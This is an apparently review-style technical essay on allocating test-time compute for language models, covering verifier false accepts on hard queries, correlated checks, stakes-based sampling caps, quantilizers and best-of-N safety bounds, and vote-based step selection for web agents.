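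That variation does matter if the system tries to restore reliability by checking each accepted answer again. If checks were independent, Aksu's rule would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 18 each time, and a second check would raise reliability on the hardest query from 15% to 77%. But a wrong answer that passes one check is more likely than other wrong answers to pass another. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates the effect for a verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, with a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer. Starting from even odds, five independent checks would give 99.8% reliability, while the correlated checks give 95.3%. With ten checks, assuming independence underestimates the failure rate by a factor of about 3,000.

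Some wrong answers may pass every check from the same family of verifiers. If a share m of errors is like this, Han shows that reliability can't exceed

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)m)

even with unlimited checks and no false rejections. For m = 1%, the limit is 99% at a solve rate of 0.5, 92% at 0.1 and 50% at 0.01, so base rates return even after endless checking. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, and real blind spots could be larger or smaller. The practical advice is to add a different kind of check, such as another model family or a tool, instead of repeating the same one.

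### Which allocation rules are exposed

Rules that stop at the first acceptance and have a high cap are the most exposed to wrong acceptances, particularly if they give unused samples to unresolved queries. Iyengar simulated such a policy on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, using the public tests as the verifier. Stopping each problem at its first acceptance saved 5–25% of the budget with about the same success. Giving the saved samples to unresolved problems raised success by 0.56 points on average over a fixed plan. The policy doesn't account for the risk that a wrong acceptance ends the search, which by the base-rate argument is greatest on the problems that receive the leftover samples. The public tests rarely accepted wrong programs, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the policy would do with a more lenient verifier.

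Marginal-gain allocation risks returning less reliable answers when compute is plentiful and it spends most of the budget on queries it has almost no chance of solving. It runs the same risk when wrong answers have been accepted as correct, which makes it overestimate how often those queries can be solved.

A low cap on the number of attempts limits the loss of reliability, as does stopping after a run of failures. In the uniform example with a constant false accept rate and a cap of ten, an answer accepted on the last attempt, after nine rejections, is still 67% reliable. However, the system will stop early on some hard queries it could have solved.

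If the final check never accepts a wrong answer, precision is 100% at every solve rate, and a longer search uses more compute without making the returned answer less reliable. Stroebl and colleagues give proof checkers as an example. The generate-rank-verify design also has this property if its final verification step is sound.

The precision argument doesn't apply to voting, or to a system that reasons for longer and returns a single answer, because neither uses a verifier to choose among candidates.

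## Do experiments find that scorers fail most on hard and unfamiliar queries?

In the worked examples above, the verifier had the same error rates on nearly every query, but reliability still fell on hard queries because correct answers were scarce. If real scorers also make more mistakes on hard or unfamiliar queries, a long search returns even worse answers than those examples suggest.

To tell these two effects apart, researchers have to measure separately how often a scorer accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Reporting only how many of the accepted answers were wrong isn't enough, because that figure depends both on how accurately the scorer judges answers and on how many right answers it was given.

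### Searches that discard the right path

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares the coverage of beam search with that of repeated independent sampling at equal numbers of solutions, such as 32 from each. The beam search drew eight continuations of each partial solution it kept.

The experiments used two kinds of verifier. The outcome verifier estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and the process verifier estimates whether each step is correct. To create unfamiliar problems, the experiments left one difficulty level of MATH out of the training data and tested on that level. The table shows the coverage of search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B.

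| MATH level | Outcome verifier: 1 solution | 32 solutions | Process verifier: 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

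Search beat sampling at every difficulty level with one solution but lost at every level with 32, even though it generated roughly eight times as many steps. The outcome verifier's losses grew steadily with difficulty, from 3.1 points on level 1 to 23.9 on level 5, and reached 32.8 on level 5 when the training data excluded that level.

The process verifier's losses were larger but peaked at level 4. Repeated sampling probably solves fewer level 5 problems, so the search would have less coverage to lose there. Yu and colleagues also suspect that noisy labels in the process verifier's training data weakened it.

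These losses are in coverage, not in the accuracy of a chosen answer. Repeated sampling gets credit if any of its 32 answers is right, as if a perfect selector had picked it, while the search has already relied on an imperfect verifier at every step. This may be why the pattern differs from that of Snell and colleagues, who graded the answer the system finally returned and found that beam search got worse on easy questions. Yu and colleagues also gave every problem the same budget and used only 7B models. They note that larger verifiers or more training data might reduce the losses.

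In 77–89% of failed searches under the outcome verifier, the search had at least one promising partial solution at some step and dropped all of them. For DeepSeekMath, the share was 89% on GSM8K and 80% on the harder MATH problems. Verifier errors therefore explain most failures on both datasets, but not a larger share on the harder one.

The dropped paths were mostly at steps where few candidates were promising. That could happen even if the verifier were equally good at every step. Suppose a search keeps 8 of 64 candidates at random, so that its selection is equally poor at every step. If 16 of the 64 could lead to the right answer, it loses all 16 of them 9% of the time. If only four could, it loses all four 58% of the time, and if only one could, it loses that one 88% of the time.

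### Answers that took several attempts to find

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on choosing training examples for mathematical reasoning, includes an audit that is closer to what a stopping rule does. A common method is to sample until a checker accepts an answer and then train the model on that answer, so Rao and colleagues checked how many accepted answers were bad.

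Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight responses to each problem, and a program accepted those whose final answer matched the answer key. The problems fell into three groups. In the first, one of the first two responses was accepted and the other was rejected. In the second, the first two were rejected and at least one of the next two was accepted. In the third, the first four were rejected and at least one of the next four was accepted. Three people with or working towards mathematics doctorates then graded 100 accepted responses from each group, one grader per response, without knowing which group it came from. Two language models judged 1,000 responses from each group.

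| Attempts needed | Human graders | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | Calculated for a constant checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% | 37% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% | 49% |

The first three percentage columns give the share of accepted responses that each grader judged to be false positives. With 100 responses per group, the human figures have margins of error of nine or ten points. Chance could explain the rise from 28% to 35%, but it is very unlikely to explain a rise from 28% to 49%.

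"False positive" has a slightly different meaning here than it has so far. Every graded response had already matched the answer key, so most of the false positives were probably right answers with bad reasoning. The model judges were told to pass a response only if its conclusion was right and its reasoning was sound, and to fail lucky guesses. The paper doesn't give the standard that the human graders used.

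One of its examples, from a Llama model, breaks down into strings of unrelated words but still ends on 2.414, which is √2 + 1 to three decimal places. That response is adequate for someone who needs only the number, but not for someone who needs the derivation. Answer keys can also be flawed, and the key for this problem gave only one of the two values the problem asked for.

The last column is a calculation that follows the previous section's example, in which all solve rates are equally likely beforehand. Count a response as right only if its reasoning is sound, and suppose the checker accepts every right response and a fixed share f of the others. After k rejections, an accepted response is bad with probability

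(k + 1)f ÷ (1 + (k + 1)f)

The three groups correspond to one, two and four rejections. With f set to 19.4%, the formula matches the graders' figure for the first group by construction. It then gives 37% and 49% for the other two groups, where the graders found 35% and 49%.

A checker with a constant false accept rate is therefore enough to explain the audit's results. Rao and colleagues also assume a constant rate in their appendix, where they prove that false positives still rise with the number of attempts. A good fit to three noisy numbers doesn't rule out a checker that also gets worse, and the even spread of solve rates is only a convenient guess. But the audit can't be used as evidence that checkers get worse on hard problems.

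The model judges flagged far fewer responses than people did, which matters to anyone who plans to measure a checker's errors with another model. But the size of this gap changed little with the number of attempts. The DeepSeek model flagged 42%, 53% and 50% as many responses as the human graders did, and the Qwen model flagged 24%, 27% and 26% as many. These ratios are rough because people and models graded different samples, but they don't suggest that the judges missed a larger share of the bad responses on harder problems.

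Bad reasoning behind right answers can also become more common with difficulty when there is no search. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues introduced Minerva, a family of Google models trained further on mathematical text, in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022). They hand-checked single answers from the 62B version to 20 MATH questions at each difficulty level. Among answers that matched the key, the share with incomplete or incorrect reasoning was under 5% on level 1, 10% on level 2, under 5% on level 3, 15% on level 4 and 30% on level 5. The level 5 figure represents at most six answers.

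Lewkowycz and colleagues also looked at problems where the vote was wrong and exactly one of 256 samples matched the answer key, and estimated that 30% of those matches were false positives. Rao and colleagues found a higher share after only five to eight attempts, so either the graders applied different standards or the two models make very different kinds of mistakes. The percentages from one audit are a poor guide to another system, even if the direction is the same.

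### What verifiers get wrong on harder problems

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the two error rates separately in *Variation in Verification*, so their experiment is the most useful of these for deciding whether scorers themselves get worse. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 64 answers to each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. Each model also verified answers by writing an explanation and then a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

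For each problem, the verifiers judged eight answers from every model, four right and four wrong where possible. Zhou and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty by its average solve rate across all 15 models and divided the problems into four equal groups.

As problems got harder, verifiers rejected more of the right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter and 0.6% in the easiest, figures that appear to come from this experiment. The verifiers' ability to reject wrong answers did not consistently rise or fall with difficulty in any of the three subjects.

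Zhou and colleagues think this happens because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with the same five coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The right answer is 1/3, but GPT-4o got 1/5 and rejected a correct solution because it didn't match.

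To see how common this was, they had another model read GPT-4o's explanations for its wrongful rejections. On hard problems, 39.1% of the explanations contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. Such mistakes therefore don't appear to account for most of the wrongful rejections, although the other model may have missed some.

A verifier that works this way can do worse than a coin toss when there are few possible answers. Suppose there are three choices and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones because they match its own. Zhou and colleagues found something like this on hard text-reasoning problems, where the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected fell below 50%. Such a verifier accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, so its approval makes an answer less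 likely to be correct. Sampling until it accepts an answer would be worse than returning the first sample.

On hard mathematics problems, which have many possible answers, the same average levelled off at about 65%, and more capable verifiers did little better. Zhou and colleagues also tested what verification adds by drawing 64 answers and picking at random from those the verifier accepted. On both the hardest and the easiest problems, using either GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier improved accuracy by roughly ten points at most. The easiest problems left little room for improvement, but on the hardest, neither verifier achieved much of the improvement that was possible.

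Zhou and colleagues repeated the measurements with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their reasoning modes. These two tests matter more for today's verifiers than the main experiment does, because most current systems reason at length before answering. Like the other verifiers, these two recognised fewer right answers on harder problems. But they also became worse at rejecting wrong answers as difficulty rose, in all three subjects, which the others did not. This is direct evidence that both kinds of error increase on hard problems for reasoning verifiers, though it comes from only two models of one family.

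Gupta and Joshi's survey gives more evidence that the size of the problem depends on the verifier. In one study it covers, general language models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost about eight.

### Stronger models make more convincing mistakes

How often verifiers accepted wrong answers depended more on which model wrote the answers than on how difficult the problems were. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same general pattern across the three subjects. Zhou and colleagues limited this comparison to problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the stronger models' errors didn't come from a harder set of problems.

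Weak models contradict themselves, make arithmetic errors or stop without giving an answer, and verifiers detect these faults. Stronger models are more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason correctly from it. A separate model checked the wrong answers for obvious faults and found fewer in those from stronger models. Reasoning verifiers also rejected fewer wrong answers from stronger models, though the decline was smaller.

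Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and the solve rate is 50%. If the verifier rejects 68% of wrong answers, 75% of the answers it accepts are right. If it rejects only 17%, the figure is 53%, barely above the solve rate. At a solve rate of 10%, the two figures are 25% and 11%.

Filtering answers with a scorer can cancel much of the advantage of a better model. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B, but the gap fell to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. The smaller model gained more because its mistakes were easier to catch.

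When a developer switches to a stronger model, fewer queries are hard, but an adaptive rule gives those that remain long searches, in which the wrong answers look sound. A false accept rate measured on the old model's mistakes will therefore be too low. Even a rate measured on the new model may need updating if developers keep training that model without changing the verifier.

### Hard is not the same as unfamiliar

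Hard queries aren't always unfamiliar, and unfamiliar ones aren't always hard for the model that writes the answers. A competition problem may closely resemble the training data but still be hard because it needs a long calculation. A scorer trained on school mathematics may be unable to rate a tax question that the model almost always gets right.

The experiment by Yu and colleagues is the only one here that varies familiarity while holding difficulty level constant. With 32 solutions, leaving level 4 out of the training data increased the outcome verifier's loss by 6.5 points, and leaving out level 5 increased it by 8.9. The process verifier's loss rose by only 2.3 and 1.3 points. The loss increased in all four cases, but this is modest evidence that unfamiliarity has a large effect.

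They also left level 4 out of the training data for the model that wrote the solutions, not just for the verifier. That model may have produced fewer good partial solutions or different kinds of mistakes, so the results don't isolate the effect on the verifier. The level 4 problems were also only somewhat unfamiliar, because they came from the same dataset and covered the same subjects as the training problems, which included the levels on either side. A verifier trained on competition mathematics and used on legal questions would face a much greater change.

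Another result from the same study more directly implicates the verifier. Yu and colleagues chose partial solutions at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always keeping the highest-scoring ones. They then measured how often the search kept at least one promising path when one was available. At the most random setting, this rate rose by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on each of the two unfamiliar levels.

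The outcome verifier's scores run roughly from 0 to 1, so at that setting the top-scoring candidate was only about 10% more likely to be chosen than the lowest-scoring one. On unfamiliar problems, choosing almost at random was clearly better than following the verifier's ranking. Part of the gain may have come from choosing more varied candidates, because the highest-scoring partial solutions could be near copies that all fail together. The comparison with MATH also doesn't separate difficulty from familiarity, since the MATH figure covers all five difficulty levels and the unfamiliar figures cover only the two hardest.

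An answer can also be unfamiliar to a scorer when the query is familiar. Snell and colleagues had this problem when they used a verifier trained on GPT-4's solutions to score PaLM 2's, and best-of-N easily exploited it. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which a process reward model lost accuracy as reinforcement learning changed the model it was scoring. They also describe language-model judges that approved a single symbol or a stock opening phrase in place of an answer. On average, Llama-3-70B approved such responses 80.6% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6%. An ordinary model would rarely respond to a mathematics problem this way, but a longer search reaches rarer answers.

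Unfamiliar queries can also make a scorer too strict rather than too lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite tests of programs that use fixed rules to compare a final answer with an answer key. On mathematics, the area they were built for, these programs recognised 86–93% of right answers on average. On general science questions, where the same answer can take many more forms, they recognised only 35–58%. Because these programs need an answer key, they can't choose answers for new queries.

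An adaptive rule may draw more or fewer samples for an unfamiliar query, depending on how the scorer errs. If the scorer becomes stricter, it rejects good answers and the search takes longer, but an accepted answer can still be reliable. If it becomes more lenient, it accepts a wrong answer early, and the sample count doesn't reveal the mistake. A developer who checks only the longest searches would miss these errors.

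### How much of the loss comes from the scorer

Aksu's rule for the odds that an accepted answer is right allows a rough comparison.

When the solve rate falls from 50% to 5% and the scorer stays the same, the odds that an accepted answer is right fall by a factor of 19. If the scorer misses 49.0% of right answers instead of 0.6%, the odds fall by a factor of about 1.9. If it accepts 83% of wrong answers instead of 32%, as Qwen2.5-72B did when it checked the stronger model, they fall by a factor of about 2.6. These figures come from different comparisons, so their product wouldn't describe any real system, but they suggest that on a typical hard query, reliability falls more because right answers are scarce than because the scorer gets worse.

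Scarcity also explains the pattern in unit tests that Stroebl and colleagues attributed to the mix of problems. It doesn't explain why some verifiers did worse than a coin toss, or why the reasoning verifiers accepted more wrong answers as problems got harder. In those cases the scorer itself was worse on the queries where an adaptive rule would use it most.

If the verifier fails on hard queries mainly because right answers are scarce, the developer can use its average error rates and a better estimate of the solve rate to decide when to stop trusting accepted answers. If the verifier itself becomes less accurate on hard queries, the developer needs error rates measured on those queries. Measuring them takes a lot of compute, because a query with a solve rate of 1% takes about 100 samples to produce one right answer on which to test the verifier.

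All these experiments used models well behind today's best, and newer models could shift the results in either direction. A stronger verifier can solve more problems itself, so it should reject fewer right answers, but a stronger answering model makes mistakes that are harder to detect. As both improve, the problems that count as hard will also shift towards those that neither model can solve, where Zhou and colleagues found that better verifiers helped least.

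None of these studies compares how often adaptive and equal allocation return a wrong answer that the scorer accepted. Yu and colleagues gave every problem the same budget, Rao and colleagues grouped problems by attempts after the fact, and Zhou and colleagues drew 64 answers to every problem. A fair comparison would use the same scorer and average budget for both methods, and would grade the returned answers independently at each level of difficulty. It might not need new samples, because Zhou and colleagues' verification tests produced a verdict on each of 64 answers per problem, along with whether the answer was right. Those data are enough to replay both methods and count the wrong answers each one returns.

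## Should higher stakes mean more samples or fewer?

A query's budget should also depend on its stakes, but it isn't obvious whether higher stakes should raise or lower it. One view is that the risk of serious errors justifies more computation, because more thought before acting prevents some of them. The opposing view is that this risk justifies weaker selection, because a longer search is more likely to turn up an answer that the scorer overrates.

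### The value of computing before acting

The argument for more computation comes from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who in 1991 defined the *value of computation* as

(expected utility of the action chosen after computing) − (expected utility of the best action now) − (cost of computing)

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) bases a training reward on this quantity. Summarizing Russell and Wefald's work, Liu (1999) writes that computing isn't worthwhile when the time it takes outweighs the gain or when it can't change the decision.

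To see why the second case matters, suppose a system has one proposed bug fix that has a 90% chance of being right. A right fix is worth 1, a wrong one loses L, and doing nothing is worth 0. The system can first run a free check that accepts 90% of right fixes and 5% of wrong ones.

| Loss from a wrong fix | Best result without the check | Best result with the check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
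| 1 | 0.80 | 0.805 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.785 | 0.385 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The check becomes more valuable as the loss grows to 9, where applying an unchecked fix is no better than doing nothing. After that, its value falls. Above a loss of 162, even a fix that passed the check would be too risky to apply, so the check can't change the decision. Higher stakes therefore justify more computation only if the computation is reliable enough to make acting worthwhile.

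*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* applied a closely related measure, the expected value of computation, in a high-stakes medical domain. The program decided how much effort to spend before acting, using incomplete information about how well its own methods performed.

In this theory, free computation never makes a decision worse on average, because a rational decision-maker can ignore the result. But extra samples can hurt best-of-N, because it always chooses from all the samples drawn.

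### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalized the argument for weaker selection in a 2016 workshop paper. Her *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of always taking the best.

A quantilizer makes any single action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If every action has some hidden cost of zero or more, it follows that

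expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

Choosing from the top 10% can therefore multiply the expected harm by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. The bound holds even if we don't know which actions carry the hidden harm.

The LessWrong essay *when to use quantilization* restates two further results from Taylor. The first is that a strategy's largest increase in any action's probability limits how good its guarantee can be, because all of the hidden harm might lie in that action. The second is that quantilizing achieves the highest estimated utility for a given limit on that increase.

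These results assume that the hidden part of the outcome is a loss that could be arbitrarily large. The essay also considers other assumptions. If hidden losses have a known limit, full optimization can be the better choice. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee.

A system that returns the first sample to pass a fixed score threshold is a quantilizer, with the language model as its base distribution. If a share a of samples would pass, the system picks at random from the top share a. Its expected harm is then at most 1/a times that of a single sample from the model, and it draws 1/a samples on average. The bound on harm is therefore weakest on queries where few samples pass.

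### A cap from the factor of N

Best-of-N has a similar bound. Let ε be the probability that one sample is bad, for instance because it contains malicious code. The system can return a bad sample only if it has drawn one, so

P(returned answer is bad) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^N ≤ Nε

This holds for any scorer, however poor. Best-of-10 therefore has the same ceiling as a quantilizer that uses the top 10%, but the quantilizer's choice scores higher on average, ranking at the 95th percentile rather than the 91st. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *explained simply quantilizers*, describes best-of-N as simpler to implement and almost as good.

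Under this bound, a developer can keep the chance of returning a bad answer within a tolerance δ by drawing at most δ/ε samples. If one sample in 1,000 is bad and the developer will tolerate a 1% chance of returning one, the limit is 10 samples. If higher stakes reduce the tolerance to 0.1%, the limit falls to one.

ε is hard to estimate. A developer who finds no bad output in 3,000 samples for a query can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but that is a lot of sampling to justify a cap of 10. A few test samples reveal very little. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests and found that the share with at least one harmful response rose from 1.6% to 74.0% with 10,000 samples per request.

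For a stopping rule, the bound uses the average number of samples drawn for the query instead of the cap. Across many queries, however, an adaptive rule can raise the overall risk without raising the average number of samples. The earlier plan gives 4 samples to the easiest 80% of queries and 64 to the rest. If bad samples are ten times as common on the hard queries, the ceiling on bad answers is 2.9 times as high as with 16 samples for every query.

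Real systems can reach the worst case, though they may do much better. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study systems that discard answers a safety filter rejects and return the remaining answer with the highest reward score. They construct a case where one safe output and one unsafe output both pass the filter, and the unsafe one scores higher. If each sample has probability ε of being the unsafe output, the chance of returning it is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^N. With ε at 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500.

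The filter and reward model in this example can both be very accurate on average, because they err only on unsafe outputs, which are rare. In experiments with language models, Wachi and colleagues found that unsafe selections increased with N mainly because unsafe answers became more likely to outscore every safe candidate.

Even when nobody can estimate ε, the bound suggests that the best N falls as the possible harm grows. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that best-of-N gets N/(N + 1) on average, and let k be the expected hidden loss from one sample in the same units. The guaranteed value is then

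N/(N + 1) − kN

The best N is 31 when k is 0.001, 9 when it is 0.01 and 2 when it is 0.1. Making the hidden harm 100 times as severe cuts the best number of samples by a factor of about 15.

### When accepted bugs have a price

The factor-of-N bound is useless for common errors, because if a single sample is wrong 80% of the time, N times 80% exceeds 100% with just two samples. For these errors, the developer needs to know whether the answers that pass the verifier are right often enough to be worth using.

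Stroebl and colleagues measured this on HumanEval with the experiment described earlier, which uses the original unit tests to accept programs and a larger set of tests to grade them. They drew 200 programs per problem from each model, then simulated a developer who tries up to K of them in random order and uses the first that passes the original tests. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and finding no passing program scored 0. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times with different orders and did not deduct points for compute.

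Repeated sampling is usually measured with no loss for a wrong program, which makes more attempts look better. With a loss of 4, the best number of attempts, K, was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. Across the settings tested, the best K was often below 10. It was zero when the model was weak enough or the loss high enough, so the developer would do better not to ask the model.

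This happens because, as described earlier, programs accepted after more failures are more often wrong. Models whose false positives rose slowly, such as Code Llama, could make more attempts before the losses outweighed the gains, especially when the loss was small.

The wrong programs that passed the original tests were often plausible. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set had worse naming, line lengths and comments than correct ones.

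Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models had higher false positive rates on both HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks. For some models, even the programs that passed the original tests were right less often than a single program from GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could bring those models level with it. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write more fragile code. Part of the difference must also come from weaker models writing fewer correct programs to begin with.

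Later work supports the main findings. Iyengar proved that precision puts a ceiling on this kind of sampling, and the human graders in Rao and colleagues' audit found more bad responses among those that took more attempts. But the low numbers apply to a particular kind of verifier. A sound final check, as in Dughmi and colleagues' method, removes the loss. Extra attempts also helped slightly in Iyengar's programming-contest simulation, where the tests were stricter, although the simulation attached no extra penalty to wrong programs.

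The models are also old, and the tasks and tests don't come from professional programmers working on a real product. Stroebl and colleagues point out that developers usually lack human-written tests for new code, and that tests written by a model might also reject correct programs. They don't claim to know the ratio of loss to benefit in any actual deployment.

### How reliable the next acceptance must be

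The same trade-off gives a simple stopping threshold. Let B be the benefit of a right answer, L the loss from a wrong one, and r the probability that the next answer the verifier accepts will be right. Abstaining is worth 0, and using the accepted answer is worth

rB − L(1 − r)

This is positive only if

r > L/(B + L)

The system should stop sampling once r drops below the threshold. Each rejection lowers r, so further sampling can't bring it back up.

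The table applies this rule to the earlier uniform example, in which every solve rate is equally likely beforehand and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. There is no penalty for drawing more samples. The last column uses the earlier variation in which the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers on half the queries and 9% on the other half.

| Loss, relative to benefit | Reliability needed | Cap | Cap if strictness varies |
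|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 67% | 10 | 35 |
| 4 | 80% | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 89% | 2 | 2 |

In this example the cap is roughly B/(fL), where L is the loss and f is the false accept rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Doubling either L or f roughly halves the cap. Variation in the verifier's strictness changes the cap a lot when the loss is small but hardly at all when it is large, because a low cap stops sampling before there are enough rejections to show whether the verifier is strict.

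Using the wrong cap can be worse than not answering. When the loss is 8 and the benefit is 1, the average net benefit per query is 0.29 with a cap of 2. With a cap of 20, which is right for a loss of 1, it is slightly below zero.

Other assumptions give quite different caps. In Stroebl and colleagues' two-type model of Llama-3.1-8B, where the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs, losses of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give caps of 2, 1, 1 and 0. But the reliability of an accepted program levels off at 37%, so there is no reason to cap sampling if the loss is less than about 0.6 times the benefit. Developers should therefore estimate the mix of solve rates and the false accept rate for their own system, and treat the table's numbers as an illustration.

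A loss threshold also gives a reason to set hopeless queries aside, as some other fields already do. Bae used language-model agents to survey 251 papers from twelve fields that divide repeated attempts or measurements between items. Fields that drew on classical allocation theory allocated them by marginal value and gave up on hopeless items. Fields that adopted adaptive computation without that theory, including repeated sampling from language models, tended to give harder items more. An exception was the allocation of attempts during reinforcement learning, where a direct training signal led researchers to the better rule without the theory.

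### More checks instead of more candidates

The two views conflict only if more computation means more candidates. A system can also use the extra computation to recheck each accepted candidate. This lowers the false accept rate, which makes accepted answers more reliable and allows a longer search.

Suppose a second check has the same error rates as the first, and the system returns an answer only if both accept it. The next table shows the caps when the two checks err independently, and when their verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, as in Han's example.

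| Loss, relative to benefit | One check | Two checks, correlated errors | Two checks, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 400 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 200 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 | 50 |

The second check is worth more when the stakes are higher, as the theory of the value of computation implies. With a loss of 1, an independent second check raises the average result per query from 0.76 to 0.97. With a loss of 8, the average rises from 0.29 to 0.89, or to 0.59 if the checks' errors are correlated. These results don't account for the compute the checks use, though the second check only has to run on candidates that pass the first.

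Checks also help with rare, severe harms. If a check misses a share m of bad outputs, the upper bound on the chance of returning one falls from Nε to Nmε. A check that catches 95% of them offsets a twentyfold increase in the number of samples. Selection can still pick one of the 5% that the check misses, which is the situation Wachi and colleagues analyse, so the developer still needs to cap the number of samples.

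For a high-stakes query, the best use of compute is usually to draw a few candidates and check them thoroughly in different ways. A larger search makes sense if the checks are good enough to handle more candidates. If no available check can make an accepted answer reliable enough, the system should abstain or pass the query to a person.

### Agents that vote on each step

An *agent* is a language-model system that takes a series of actions, such as clicking links or running commands. It can sample several candidates for each action and vote, but each action affects later steps. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) makes this point about the Beer Game, a supply-chain simulation in which each order affects later inventories, backlogs and shipments. Combining several samples should steady the agent's decisions if they vary because of random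 sampling, but it won't help if the agent's strategy is poor.

*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called CATTS on agents that use websites. At every step the agent samples five candidate actions, and a language model groups those that mean the same thing. If the candidates mostly agree, the agent takes the most common action. If they don't, an extra model call, the *arbiter*, chooses one based on the page and the candidates. CATTS therefore makes a more careful choice at contested steps without sampling more candidates.

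It measures disagreement by either the vote margin between the two most common actions or entropy, which is higher when votes are more spread out. The table gives success rates and average tokens per task with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The CATTS rows use the best threshold for each benchmark.

| Method | WebArena-Lite: success | Tokens | Online-Mind2Web: success | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
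| One candidate | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Vote of 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Vote of 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |
| Arbiter at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| CATTS, by margin | 47.9% | 405,000 | 30.0% | 906,000 |
| CATTS, by entropy | 45.5% | 409,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |

CATTS beat voting on both benchmarks and used fewer tokens than a vote of five on WebArena-Lite. It still used four to five times as many tokens as an agent that samples one candidate. Plain voting made the agent worse on Online-Mind2Web, which has longer tasks. Lee and colleagues think this is because votes split between actions that differ only in wording.

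Part of the advantage comes from choosing the threshold after seeing the results. CATTS averaged 45.6% across all the thresholds tried on WebArena-Lite. However, in a separate calibration test, choosing the threshold on 10% of the tasks lost at most 1.1 points. The Online-Mind2Web results come from a single run, which a language model graded.

The arbiter could also do harm when the candidates already agreed. Across 495 runs with an arbiter at every step, the agent succeeded 46.9% of the time when the arbiter never overruled a strong majority and 35.0% of the time when it did so at least once. The overrides may not have caused this gap, since longer runs give the arbiter more chances to overrule and may also be harder. But the gap fits the finding that the arbiter did worse than voting on tasks with little disagreement and better on the others.

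A split vote measures uncertainty about the next action, not the harm a mistake would do. CATTS would call the arbiter if five candidates disagreed about which of two harmless search phrases to type, but not if all five proposed deleting the same folder. Suppose the search is wrong half the time, with a loss of 1 per mistake, and the deletion is wrong 2% of the time, with a loss of 500. The expected loss is 0.5 for the search and 10 for the deletion, so checking the deletion could be worth twenty times as much.

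TrACE, a training-free method from *Don't Overthink It* (2026), has the same limitation. It draws more candidates at steps where the first few disagree.

### Actions that can't be undone

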